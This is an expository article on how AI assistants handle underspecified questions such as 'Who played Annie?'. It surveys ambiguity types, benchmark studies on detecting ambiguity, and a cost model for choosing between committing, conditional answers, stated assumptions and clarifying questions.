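# Conditional answers to underspecified questions

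## Underspecified questions and the ways to answer them

"Who played Annie?" has at least three correct answers. Aileen Quinn played the title role in the 1982 film musical, Alicia Morton in Disney's 1999 television version, and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 remake. Su and Cardie (2026) use the question in *Knowing but Not Showing* to illustrate a common gap between what people type and what they mean. The person asking usually has one film in mind and doesn't notice that the question also fits the others.

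A reading of an underspecified question is one of the specific questions it could mean. When a question has several readings, an AI assistant can reply in five ways.

| Kind of reply | What it looks like for "Who played Annie?" |
|---|---|
| Committing | "Quvenzhané Wallis." |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming you mean the 2014 film, Quvenzhané Wallis." |
| Conditional answer | "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn; in the 1999 television version, Alicia Morton; in the 2014 film, Quvenzhané Wallis." |
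| Clarifying question | "Which version do you mean: 1982, 1999 or 2014?" |
| Abstention | "I can't answer that as it stands." |

A conditional answer consists of branches, and each branch joins one condition ("in the 1982 film") to the answer that holds under it.

Suppose the user has just watched the 1982 film. Committing to the 2014 film gives this user the wrong name with no sign of doubt, which is a confident error even though the name is right for someone else. Stating the assumption also gives the wrong name, but the words "the 2014 film" let the user notice the mismatch and ask again. The conditional answer contains the right name plus two the user doesn't need. A clarifying question takes an extra turn before the user gets any name. Abstention avoids a wrong answer but is fairly useless, since the assistant knows all three names. None of these responses is best in every case. Berant,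 Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, point out that a list of readings is cumbersome on a small screen or in a spoken reply, and that a best guess may be good enough when little is at stake.

### What makes a question underspecified

An underspecified question leaves out something needed to fix a single right answer. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, emphasize context, since the words alone don't determine a unique interpretation. Their title question, a real Google search, doesn't specify which championship, which year or what "richest" measures. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, add the requirement that the readings lead to different answers. If two readings share an answer, a reply doesn't need to separate them yet, but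 a follow-up question can change that. One example is "What is the tallest building in the world?", from Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*. The same building may be tallest by both tip height and highest occupied floor, so one name answers both readings, but the two readings give different answers if the user then asks how tall it is.

Su and Cardie sort the gaps by what is missing, and their examples cover the main kinds:

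- A missing time: "Who was the president?" depends on the year (and, one might add, on the country).
- A missing place: "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has one answer for the United States and another for Britain.
- A missing version: "Who played Annie?"
- Several entities with one name: "Who is Ben Stone?" fits several unrelated fictional characters.
- Unclear scope or granularity: "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or a single battlefield.
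- More than one meaning: "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" could be a request for a literal translation or for the flower that plays that part in the culture.

Other gaps are harder to see. Huang and colleagues include requests with no agreed standard, such as one for the "best" smartwatches of 2023. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) study requests that don't specify how to calculate the answer. For example, if a user asks for the "average rental price per day" of two films, one priced at $6 for two days and the other at $6 for six, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. Both are reasonable, and a user who sees only the result can't tell which one the system computed.

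The boundaries between kinds of underspecified question are blurry. A survey of the field, *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025), found that two research groups had classified the same question, about Gwen Stacy's real name in a Spider-Man film, quite differently. For someone designing replies, the missing item (a year, a country, a film) matters more than the label, because the condition has to name that item.

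Two distinctions affect the reply. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes open questions, which have many right answers, from ambiguous ones. "Name a novel by Jane Austen" has about six right answers, but any of them will satisfy the person asking, so the reply doesn't need to branch over them. The paper also separates gaps that show in the wording from gaps that only someone who knows the subject will notice. "What's the weather like?" clearly needs a place, but there are too many possible places to list, so the sensible reply is to ask which one. "Who played Annie?" seems complete to a person who knows of only one film. Someone who knows of the others can easily name the few possible readings, so a conditional answer suits this kind of question.

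### Doubt about the question and doubt about the facts

An assistant may be unsure what the user is asking. It may also understand the question perfectly and be unsure of the answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call doubt about the meaning "denotational" uncertainty and doubt about the facts "epistemic" uncertainty. They write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as a sum over the readings *d*:

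P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) · P(d | q)

Here P(d | q) is the probability that the question stands for reading *d*, and P(a | d) is the probability of the answer given that reading. Uncertainty about either can lower the answer's overall probability, which is much of why people confuse them. Suppose that half of the people who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 2014 film, 40% mean the 1982 film and 10% mean the 1999 one, and that the assistant knows all three casts. "Quvenzhané Wallis" then has a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that someone asks a weaker assistant "Who played Annie in the 1999 television version?" and it considers two actresses equally likely. Its best answer also has a probability of 0.5. Asking the user which film they mean would resolve only the first case, and looking up the cast would resolve only the second.

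Nahum and colleagues treat ambiguity with clarifying questions and abstention, and missing knowledge with hedging, tools and better models. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It recommends that the model ask for clarification when the question is unclear, and abstain or consult an outside source when the question is clear but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

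A hedge lowers expressed confidence without naming another reading, so it doesn't resolve an underspecified question. Suppose a user asks who played Annie in the film, and the reply is "I think it was Quvenzhané Wallis, but I'm not sure." A user who meant the 1982 film doesn't learn that Aileen Quinn played the role, and if they look up Wallis, the 2014 cast list will seem to confirm the answer. A user who meant the 2014 film is given a needless reason to doubt a correct answer. A conditional answer avoids both problems by stating which film each name belongs to. A reply can also combine the two by hedging one branch, as in "Aileen Quinn in the 1982 film and, less certainly, Alicia Morton in the 1999 version."

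The separation is not clean, because a model that lacks some of the facts can miss a reading altogether. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They define world ambiguity as the number of correct answers a question admits, and model ambiguity as the number of those answers a given model can produce. If a model has information only about the 2016 film, the question's world ambiguity is two but its model ambiguity is one. On real search questions, they found that larger and more capable models produced more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set on average. A conditional answer can therefore omit the reading the user had in mind without any sign that it is incomplete.

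### How common the problem is

The standard evidence comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). Its questions come from NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google and that have answers in Wikipedia. Earlier work had assumed that each question had one answer. Min and colleagues paid crowdworkers to look for every plausible answer to 14,042 of them.

The work had two stages. In the first, a worker searched English Wikipedia for answers to the question. If there were several, the worker rewrote the question for each one, changing it as little as possible so that only that answer fit. For questions whose answer changes with time, such as when the new season of a series comes out, workers covered at most the three latest events before 2018, to keep the list manageable. In the second stage, another worker compared the lists from two first-stage workers and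 approved, rejected or merged them. Only the development and test questions went through both stages, while a single worker handled each training question and nobody checked the result.

Annotators found more than one answer for about half of the questions: 51% in the development set, 56% in the test set and 47% in the training set. The training figure is presumably lower because one worker annotated each question and found fewer readings than the two workers and a checker used for the other sets. The test figure is probably high because the way NQ-Open was assembled put too many hard questions into its test set.

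The safest interpretation is that a diligent person can find a second answer for about half of the searches in this dataset. The share for which real users would want different answers must be lower, but the data don't show what it is. One example in the dataset is "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered at a London cinema on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November. Both dates are defensible, but it's hard to believe that many searchers wanted the premiere. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) complains more generally that the annotations record what workers could find on Wikipedia, which need not be what the searchers meant. Berant and colleagues found implausible readings when they inspected the data and filtered them out before use. Huang and colleagues compared several language models on labelled questions to find the best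 detector of underspecification. They left the dataset out of the main set of those questions, partly because workers had applied inconsistent thresholds for what counts as underspecified. The agreement figures are consistent with that. When Min and colleagues scored two first-stage workers' answer lists against each other, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and surplus answers, was 60.8 out of 100. Agreement between the researchers and the checked lists was much better, at 89.0, on a sample of 50.

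Huang and colleagues later used another method and found a similar range. They had a language model classify questions from four popular benchmarks, and it labeled 16% underspecified in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53% in FRAMES, whose questions require several steps of research. These percentages are rough, since the classifier agreed with human labels only 71% to 77% of the time. Their more telling result came from having a model rewrite the underspecified questions to be precise, which raised GPT-4o's score on those from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, from 37.0% to 57.3%. That gain is an upper bound, because the rewriting model had seen the expected answers. On the quiz questions, another model did slightly worse after the rewrite. Still, much of what looks like ignorance on these benchmarks comes from models interpreting a question differently than the benchmark intended.

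Models mostly respond to underspecified questions by committing to one reading. Su and Cardie tested ten now-dated models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation. Most gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and the model that asked clarifying questions most often did so for about 5% of ambiguous questions. Newer models do better but are still unreliable. Xu and colleagues gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 204 database requests that each left one calculation open, and told them to state their assumptions and supply alternatives. Among the requests for which a model could compute both readings when asked for each separately, it returned both only 15% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. *FinInteract* (2026) reports that frontier models also took the naive reading of ambiguous finance questions instead of clarifying.

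### From lists of answers to answers with conditions

Tanjim and colleagues group the research on handling such questions into three families. In query rewriting, the system turns the question into a precise one and answers that, which to the user looks like committing to one reading. They rate this the riskiest approach because a wrong guess affects every later step and the user never sees it. Clarifying questions avoid the guess but annoy people when there are too many. Long answers that cover all the readings fall in between, since they need no extra turn but can become too long. Work on long answers has moved steadily toward making the conditions explicit. A bare list ("Aileen Quinn, Alicia Morton or Quvenzhané Wallis") is complete but nearly useless to someone who doesn't know which actress goes with which film, so Min and colleagues asked for a rewritten question beside each answer.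 In the ASQA dataset (2022), the answer is a single prose passage covering the readings. CondAmbigQA, one of the datasets used in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), supplies a written condition for the reading the asker has in mind. Saparina and Lapata train models to produce explicit pairs of interpretation and answer.

In the invented figures from earlier, an assistant that always commits to the 2014 film gives half of its users a confident wrong answer, despite knowing every relevant fact. If it gives all three branches, every user sees the right name but has to pick it out. That is easy for "Who played Annie?" because people generally know which film they have in mind. It is harder for another question from AmbigQA, "How many episode in seven deadly sins season 2?" The answer is 25 without the OVA episode (an animation made for release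 on video) and 26 with it. A viewer who has never heard of an OVA can't say which number they wanted, and may have asked to avoid having to find out. Success in simulation is limited evidence that users can choose between branches, because in the training set-up of Berant and colleagues, the simulated user receives the intended reading in advance and uses it to choose the matching part of the reply.

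It is still unclear whether conditional answers prevent confident errors or leave the user to pick out the right answer, and perhaps to make the same error themselves. Testing this requires checking whether the reply contains the right answer, which answer the user takes away, and how much work the user did to reach it.

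## Detecting that a question has more than one reading

An assistant can only write branches for readings it has noticed. It can miss a reading that people do mean, or find several readings in a question that has only one plausible reading. Users easily notice the second error because they get a needless clarifying question or branches they never wanted, but a missed reading leaves no trace in the reply. Users therefore probably complain more about the second error, so complaints are a poor guide to which error is more common.

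### Asking the model directly

The simplest method is to show a model the question and ask whether it is ambiguous. Su and Cardie did this with ten models and 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous. Their prompt defined both terms and asked for a verdict, an explanation and a list of any readings. In a separate run, the models simply answered the questions. The table gives the models' results without retrieved text, in percent.

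| Model | Correct answers: unambiguous / ambiguous | Correct verdicts: unambiguous / ambiguous | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.7 / 53.2 | 48.2 / 75.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 / 53.4 | 38.1 / 80.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 68.2 / 55.1 | 94.1 / 15.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.9 / 49.0 | 39.5 / 65.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.5 / 43.8 | 50.8 / 60.3 | 0.5 |
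| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.3 / 45.9 | 58.6 / 61.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.9 / 54.8 | 69.6 / 54.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.4 / 43.7 | 38.4 / 68.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.9 / 37.9 | 31.8 / 69.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.9 / 25.2 | 36.7 / 68.0 | 0.3 |

The two verdict figures have to be read together, because GPT-4o recognized 80.3% of the ambiguous questions but also called 61.9% of the unambiguous ones ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and missed 85% of the ambiguous ones. Averaged across the two classes, the ten models scored between 51% and 62%, where a coin flip would score 50%. They also called questions ambiguous after annotators had rewritten them to have a single reading, and GPT-4o did this for about 65% of them. The title *Knowing but Not Showing* therefore somewhat overstates what the models know. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the AmbigQA labels, but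 hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

*Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from yes-or-no prompts. Llama-2-70B scored between 47% and 54% on three datasets, and asking it to reason step by step did not consistently improve its scores.

Huang and colleagues had more success with direct prompting. They compared ten open models on 855 questions from earlier datasets and 150 questions that an author trained in linguistics had checked. The best was Qwen3-4B, which reasons before it answers and outperformed models many times its size. They used it as the classifier for their estimates for the four benchmarks.

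One of the classifier's verdicts casts some doubt on the highest estimate, 53% for FRAMES. A question from that benchmark asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier flagged it because historians dispute how Franz Liszt's father died. But the question has only one reading, and the dispute is about a fact. FRAMES questions chain several facts together, so a classifier has many chances to make this mistake.

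Rewriting the flagged questions, again with access to the expected answers, helped nearly as much on two other benchmarks as on Natural Questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 34.6% to 51.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article, and from 24.4% to 41.6% on FRAMES.

Rewriting made much less difference in Su and Cardie's data. GPT-4.1 answered 53.2% of the ambiguous originals correctly and 55.0% of the rewrites. This is probably because Huang and colleagues' rewrites specify the one reading the benchmark counts as correct, while AmbigQA's cover every reading the annotators found, including obscure ones. A rewrite specifies which fact is wanted but doesn't supply it. Even the best of the ten models answered every rewrite correctly for only 21.6% of the ambiguous questions, so a conditional answer that covered all the listed readings would usually have had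 at least one wrong branch.

### Comparing several answers

Another method is to sample several answers and see whether they differ. Shi and colleagues gave a model a question and a relevant passage, asked it to list every plausible answer, repeated this several times and counted how often each answer appeared. One of their examples is "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?" If "Dami Im" and "Simon & Garfunkel" both appear repeatedly, the question probably has two readings. A name that appears once is more likely a mistake. Shi and colleagues trained a small classifier on these counts, and with Llama-2-70B it was right 62% to 71% of the time, well above the yes-or-no prompt. The passages made the task easier than answering from memory, since a passage may mention both readings.

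A question with only one reading can also produce different answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* gives the example "Where is the Colosseum?", which produces "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe", all true at once. By contrast, "What is the capital of Georgia?" produces "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta", which can't both be right under one reading. A detector that measures only how much answers vary flags both questions. In the paper's tests with Qwen2.5-14B, such a detector had an F1 score of 49.7 on ambiguous questions and 2.4 on unambiguous ones, because it called nearly everything ambiguous.

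The paper's detector checks each pair of candidate answers for contradiction and scored 61.3 and 85.7. Part of its lead over competing detectors comes from training on labels that use the same definition of ambiguity. On a separate dataset, it scored 79.2 for ambiguous questions, against 71.1 for the best competitor. The contradiction test also helps with writing replies, because compatible answers fit into one sentence ("in Rome, Italy") without branches.

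Sampling also misses readings. If a model answers "Quvenzhané Wallis" every time, the question looks clear. Agreement between samples can serve as a confidence score for an answer, but it doesn't show that the model accounted for the other films.

### Clarifying the question before answering it

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a method that separates disagreement due to readings from disagreement due to ignorance. It works as follows:

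1. A model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "Annie means the 1982 film".
2. The answering model receives the question with each clarification in turn and answers it ten times. Answers with the same meaning count as one.
3. The answers from all the clarified versions go into one pool, and the method measures the disagreement in the pool.
4. It also measures the disagreement within each clarified version and takes the average.
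5. The first figure minus the second is the disagreement that clarification removed.

The measure of disagreement is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. It is 0 bits when all the answers agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two. In symbols, with A for the answer and C for the clarification:

H(A) = I(A; C) + average of H(A | C)

The mutual information I(A; C) is the part due to the readings. The last term is what remains once the reading is fixed, and it mostly reflects missing knowledge.

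Suppose the only films are those of 1982 and 2014, both are equally likely, and the assistant answers correctly for each. The pool of answers is half "Quinn" and half "Wallis", so the disagreement is 1 bit. The answers within each clarified version all agree, so clarification removes the whole bit. Now suppose the question names the 1999 television version, and the assistant answers "Alicia Morton" half the time and one wrong name the other half. The disagreement is again 1 bit, but clarification removes none of it. In the last case in the table, the assistant answers correctly for 2014, but for 1982 it sometimes answers "Quinn" and sometimes gives a wrong name.

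| Case | Pooled answers | Total | Left after clarification | Due to readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, both casts known | Wallis 50%, Quinn 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One reading, cast uncertain | Morton 50%, wrong name 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two readings, one cast uncertain | Wallis 50%, Quinn 25%, wrong name 25% | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |

Only the top and bottom cases need branches. Because the pool contains answers to clarified questions, the method can also catch a model that outputs "Wallis" every time it is given the original wording.

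Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 Turbo answering. They report AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous question gets a higher score than a random unambiguous one, so guessing would score 50%. Asking the model directly gave 55.0%, and the entropy of its plain answers gave 54.9%. Their method gave 71.7% with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 89.8% with the dataset's own. Most of the error with GPT-4's clarifications therefore came from the clarifications themselves, not from how the method calculates the score.

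A bad list can cause either failure. If the clarifying model has no information about the 1982 film, the method misses that reading. If it adds a far-fetched reading with a different answer, such as the London premiere of the Harry Potter film, the score goes up for no good reason.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, look only at what the user might mean, not at answers to the original question. In their method, Intent-Sim, a model writes a clarifying question and then plays the user, answering it ten times. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Eight of the ten simulated replies chose awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

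They judged Intent-Sim by how well it picked the questions where clarification would improve the answer. With GPT-3, clarifying the 30% of questions it ranked highest gave 49% of the gain from clarifying all of them. Ranking by the entropy of ordinary answers also gave 49%, so simulating users added nothing in that test, although it did somewhat better on some other tasks.

More recently, Tang and colleagues counted a question as ambiguous only if the model being tested could answer at least two of its readings. By that standard, most earlier detectors, including the two methods above, did little better than guessing. In their alternative, the model lists candidate answers, writes a clarified question for each, and answers those questions afresh. The method keeps a candidate only if the model reliably gives the same answer again. This removes many invented readings, but not false answers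 that the model repeats consistently.

The check matters less for larger models. On 100 carefully annotated questions, asking once for all plausible answers gave an F1 score of 23.4 with Qwen3-4B and 68.5 with GPT-5.5. The scoring counts only readings that the model can answer when they are spelled out, so GPT-5.5 lost points by leaving out readings it could have answered or by adding answers that didn't belong. For a strong model, a single request for readings and their answers is a reasonable place to start, and the results can be used to write the branches of a conditional answer.

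### How likely each reading is

Whether a question needs a conditional answer also depends on how many users intend each reading. If users split 50%, 40% and 10% between the three versions of *Annie*, the entropy of the readings is 1.36 bits. If they split 98%, 1% and 1%, it is 0.16 bits, and naming all three films would help almost nobody. In place of these shares, the detection methods use how often a model generates each reading, which may be quite different.

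Zhang and Choi show how much it matters what share of users intends each reading. When they gave every AmbigQA reading equal weight, GPT-3 gave the intended answer 22.7% of the time without clarification. When they instead treated the annotators' answer to the original question as the intended one, the figure was 51.8%, and the benefit of clarifying fell from 18 percentage points to 10. The annotators weren't the people who typed the searches, so their answers only approximate what users meant. Still, tests that weight all readings equally clearly exaggerate the harm of committing to one reading.

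Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied how people divide among the readings of a question. They took 500 questions from the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions, where the person asking sometimes replies to say whether an answer helped. In one thread, someone asked "Are chiropractors considered doctors?" and got an answer about titles and training, but had wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicine.

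Language models generated a set of possible readings for each question, and annotators judged 76% of a sample reasonable. Another model then matched every answer in the thread to the readings it addressed, giving more weight to answers with more upvotes. Entropy across the readings is low when the answerers settled on one reading and high when they couldn't tell what the person wanted.

Human and model answers both varied widely on the high-entropy questions. When people's answers converged on one reading, those of the twelve models tested often converged on a different one or still varied. Most people took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about how the person was drinking, while model answers mentioned the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol. This is a problem for any method that uses a model to simulate users, because the simulated users may favour readings that real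 users don't.

The average human answer addressed 44% of the possible readings and the average model answer 77%, even though the models had a limit of five sentences. The higher figure doesn't show that the model answers were conditional, because an answer counted as addressing a reading if it contained the relevant information, whether or not it said which reading the information was for.

The human distribution is also limited, because it records what answerers and voters took the question to mean, which may not be what the asker meant. When annotators rewrote questions to fit the askers' replies, the rewrites were further from the most popular reading than the original questions were. This is partly because Srikanth and colleagues deliberately drew 400 of the 500 exchanges from those where the asker seemed dissatisfied. A product team could get better estimates by logging which branch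 users pick or how they rephrase a question after a wrong answer.

People also let a lot of ambiguity pass. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied pairs of players building structures in Minecraft, one giving instructions and the other following them. In phrases such as "yeah, that's fine", it was often unclear what "that" referred to, but it made no difference. Builders almost never asked about ambiguous references, while language models given the same conversations asked more often. The models were sometimes right to ask. One builder guessed wrong about what "the previous one" meant and had to redo the work. At the same point, a model had asked which of two things the phrase referred to.

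### When detection doesn't reach the reply

A model that can recognize ambiguity on request may not mention it in an ordinary answer. The models in Su and Cardie's question-answering runs rarely asked for clarification, and the few requests they made were poorly matched to the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so for 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the unambiguous ones.

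Retrieved Wikipedia passages improved the models' answers but not how they handled ambiguity. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, so the gap widened. The models asked even fewer clarifying questions, and Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell to 2.4%. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, GPT-4o with passages recognized 64.2% of the unambiguous questions, up from 38.1%, but only 62.4% of the ambiguous ones, down from 80.3%. Su and Cardie think the passages act mainly as a cue that the question is answerable. That should worry designers of search-based assistants, because the passages ought to help a model find the other readings.

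The study can't show how often the models gave conditional answers and how often they committed to one reading. Its judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer, and a reply could have more than one label. A reply that names all three actresses with their films gets the same label as one that says only "Quvenzhané Wallis". The very high answer rates therefore include any conditional answers the models gave.

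The ten models are also old. Su and Cardie's appendix adds Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows a similar accuracy gap (62.1% on unambiguous questions and 50.3% on ambiguous ones), but the appendix gives no clarification rate for it. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much newer but no longer the latest. The study turned 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each listed reading. In each conversation, a simulated user had that reading in mind and corrected the model when it assumed something else. The models got no hint that the questions were ambiguous.

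Both models usually answered at once. Only 30.5% of Opus 4.6's conversations and 31.8% of GPT-5.4's were free of wrong assumptions and of repeated or irrelevant questions. A model that always committed to one of the listed readings would score about 31%, because it would guess right once per question (1,142 out of 3,649). By this measure, the newer models did no better than that. However, the test weights rare and common readings equally, which makes committing look worse than it would be with real users.

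When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and the average conversation more than doubled in length. When they instead used Intent-Sim to decide when GPT-5.4 should ask, wrong assumptions averaged 0.86 per conversation, slightly more than with no guidance.

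## Deciding whether to branch, ask, assume or commit

Once an assistant has found the plausible readings of a question and roughly estimated how likely each one is, it has to choose how to reply. Asking every time makes conversations long, while always committing to one reading produces confident errors. The choice depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause the user, compared with the effort of reading a longer answer or answering a question.

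### A simple cost model

Suppose that all the costs to the user fit on one scale, in made-up units. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the user means a given reading.
- *W* is the cost of a reply that leaves out the reading the user meant.
- *r* is the cost of reading one extra branch.
- *a* is the cost of a clarifying question, which includes reading it, answering it and waiting for the second reply.

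Number the readings from the most likely to the least likely. A reply that answers the *k* most likely readings then has an expected cost of

C(k) = W · (1 − p₁ − p₂ − … − p_k) + r · (k − 1)

The first part is the chance that the user meant something else, multiplied by the loss from that error. The second part is the extra reading. Committing is the case where k = 1. The loss from asking is *a* whatever the user meant, if the user answers correctly and the second reply is right.

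Adding branch *k* removes p_k · W of expected error and adds *r* of reading, so the branch is worth adding when

p_k · W > r

In other words, the reading's probability has to exceed r/W. The readings are in order from most to least probable, so once one fails this test, all the later ones fail too.

Suppose that 60% of users who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 2014 film, 25% the 1982 film and 15% the 1999 television version, a more lopsided split than the one used earlier. Let W = 10, r = 1 and a = 3. The first column of figures below gives the expected costs, and each of the other two changes one assumption.

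| Reply | 60/25/15 split, r = 1 | 60/25/15 split, r = 2 | 90/7/3 split, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the 2014 film | 4 | 4 | **1** |
| Two branches (2014, 1982) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Three branches | **2** | 4 | 2 |
| Clarifying question | 3 | **3** | 3 |

In the first case, committing fails 40% of users, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Adding a branch for the 1982 film leaves 15% without their answer and adds one unit of reading, so the loss falls to 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Adding a branch for the 1999 version removes the remaining error and adds another unit of reading, so the three-branch reply has the lowest loss, at 2.

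If reading each branch carries a penalty of 2, as it might in a spoken reply where the user can't skip ahead, asking becomes the best choice. A branch for the 1982 film is still worth including, since 0.25 × 10 is more than 2, but one for the 1999 version no longer is. The best conditional answer therefore has a penalty of 3.5, compared with 3 for a question.

If 90% of users mean the 2014 film, committing takes the least effort on average of the four replies. Neither of the other readings reaches the 10% threshold.

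Because the rule uses a threshold, it works fairly well even with bad estimates. Whether the share for the 1982 film is 25% or 35% doesn't matter, because both are well above 10%. Only readings near the threshold need a careful estimate, and for those, including or omitting the branch hardly affects the total. With the earlier split of 50%, 40% and 10%, for example, the third branch exactly breaks even.

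The stakes matter more. If *W*, the harm from a wrong name, is only 2, the threshold rises to 50%. The second most likely reading can't exceed 50%, so branching is never worthwhile. If someone asks for a medicine dose that differs for adults and children, *W* might be 100, and even a reading with a 2% share deserves a branch.

A designer who chooses only between asking and committing to the most likely reading will ask too often. Asking is better than committing whenever that reading's probability is below 1 − a/W, which is 70% with these figures. The first case meets that condition, but a conditional answer has a lower expected loss than either option.

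### Where a stated assumption fits

A stated assumption takes little effort to read, but it relies on the user to notice when it is wrong. Suppose reading the words "in the 2014 film" adds a loss of 0.2, and having to ask again adds a loss of 4 for a user who notices the mismatch. If every affected user notices, the expected loss in the 60/25/15 case is 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.8, slightly less than with three branches. If only half notice, the others accept the wrong name, with the full loss of 10, and the expected loss rises to 3. The stated assumption beats three branches only if more than about 92% of affected users notice.

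Users will find it much harder to spot a wrong condition they don't understand, such as "not counting the OVA", than the wrong year for a film.

In the 90/7/3 case, stating the assumption has an expected loss of 0.6 if everyone notices it and 0.9 if half do, compared with 1.0 for committing. So even when branching isn't worthwhile, it is usually worth adding a few words to say which reading the answer assumes.

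### What the cost model leaves out

The model assumes that the assistant answers correctly under every interpretation. If its answer for the 1999 version is right only 60% of the time, that branch removes 0.15 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.9 of expected error, which is less than the effort of reading it. This is a realistic worry because the models in Su and Cardie's study could seldom answer every interpretation of an ambiguous question.

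It also assumes the list of readings is complete. If 10% of users mean a version the assistant hasn't considered, such as the original Broadway production, the total for the three-branch reply is 2 + 1 = 3, the same as for asking. Asking has an advantage here because the user can name a reading that wasn't on the list.

*W* is different for each pair of readings. A user who wanted the general release date of the first Harry Potter film and got the date of the London premiere is off by twelve days, which may not matter. *r* also varies, since a branch that gives a name takes a moment to read and one that gives a different travel itinerary takes minutes.

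Other omissions are harder to quantify. Users may pick the wrong branch or prefer questions to lists (or the reverse), and an assistant that acts on a wrong reading may do something irreversible. The model also minimizes the average burden on users, which can hide a large burden on a few of them.

### What a question costs

An experiment that predates today's chat assistants gives some idea of how people cope with a long series of questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), paid crowdworkers read a product description from Amazon. The description then disappeared, and a search system tried to find the product by asking questions such as whether a given feature was relevant to it. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer they saw the sixteen best matches, and they could stop whenever they liked.

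One version of the system always used the correct answer, even when participants got it wrong, while the other used whatever they answered.

| | System used the correct answers | System used participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, average (median) | 11.4 (7) | 21 (14) |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
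| Median time per answer | 5.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The number of questions these participants answered is weak evidence of how many a chat user would accept, because they had agreed to look for a product and received $2.50 for the session. Even so, about half of the first group set their own limit at six to ten questions. Someone who wants to know who played Annie will surely tolerate far fewer.

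The participants had read the description minutes earlier and still contradicted it in 12% to 17% of their answers. The errors were concentrated in a small set of questions that participants answered incorrectly almost every time. Zou and colleagues suggest that those questions may themselves have been ambiguous.

If a user answers a clarifying question wrongly with probability *e*, the expected loss from asking becomes a + e · W. At an error rate of 12.2%, the expected loss from asking about *Annie* is 3 + 1.22 = 4.22, which is worse than committing. In the case where asking was the best choice, an error rate of 5% eliminates its advantage over two branches. Users are unlikely to err that often about which film they mean, but these rates may be about right for questions that use terms they barely know.

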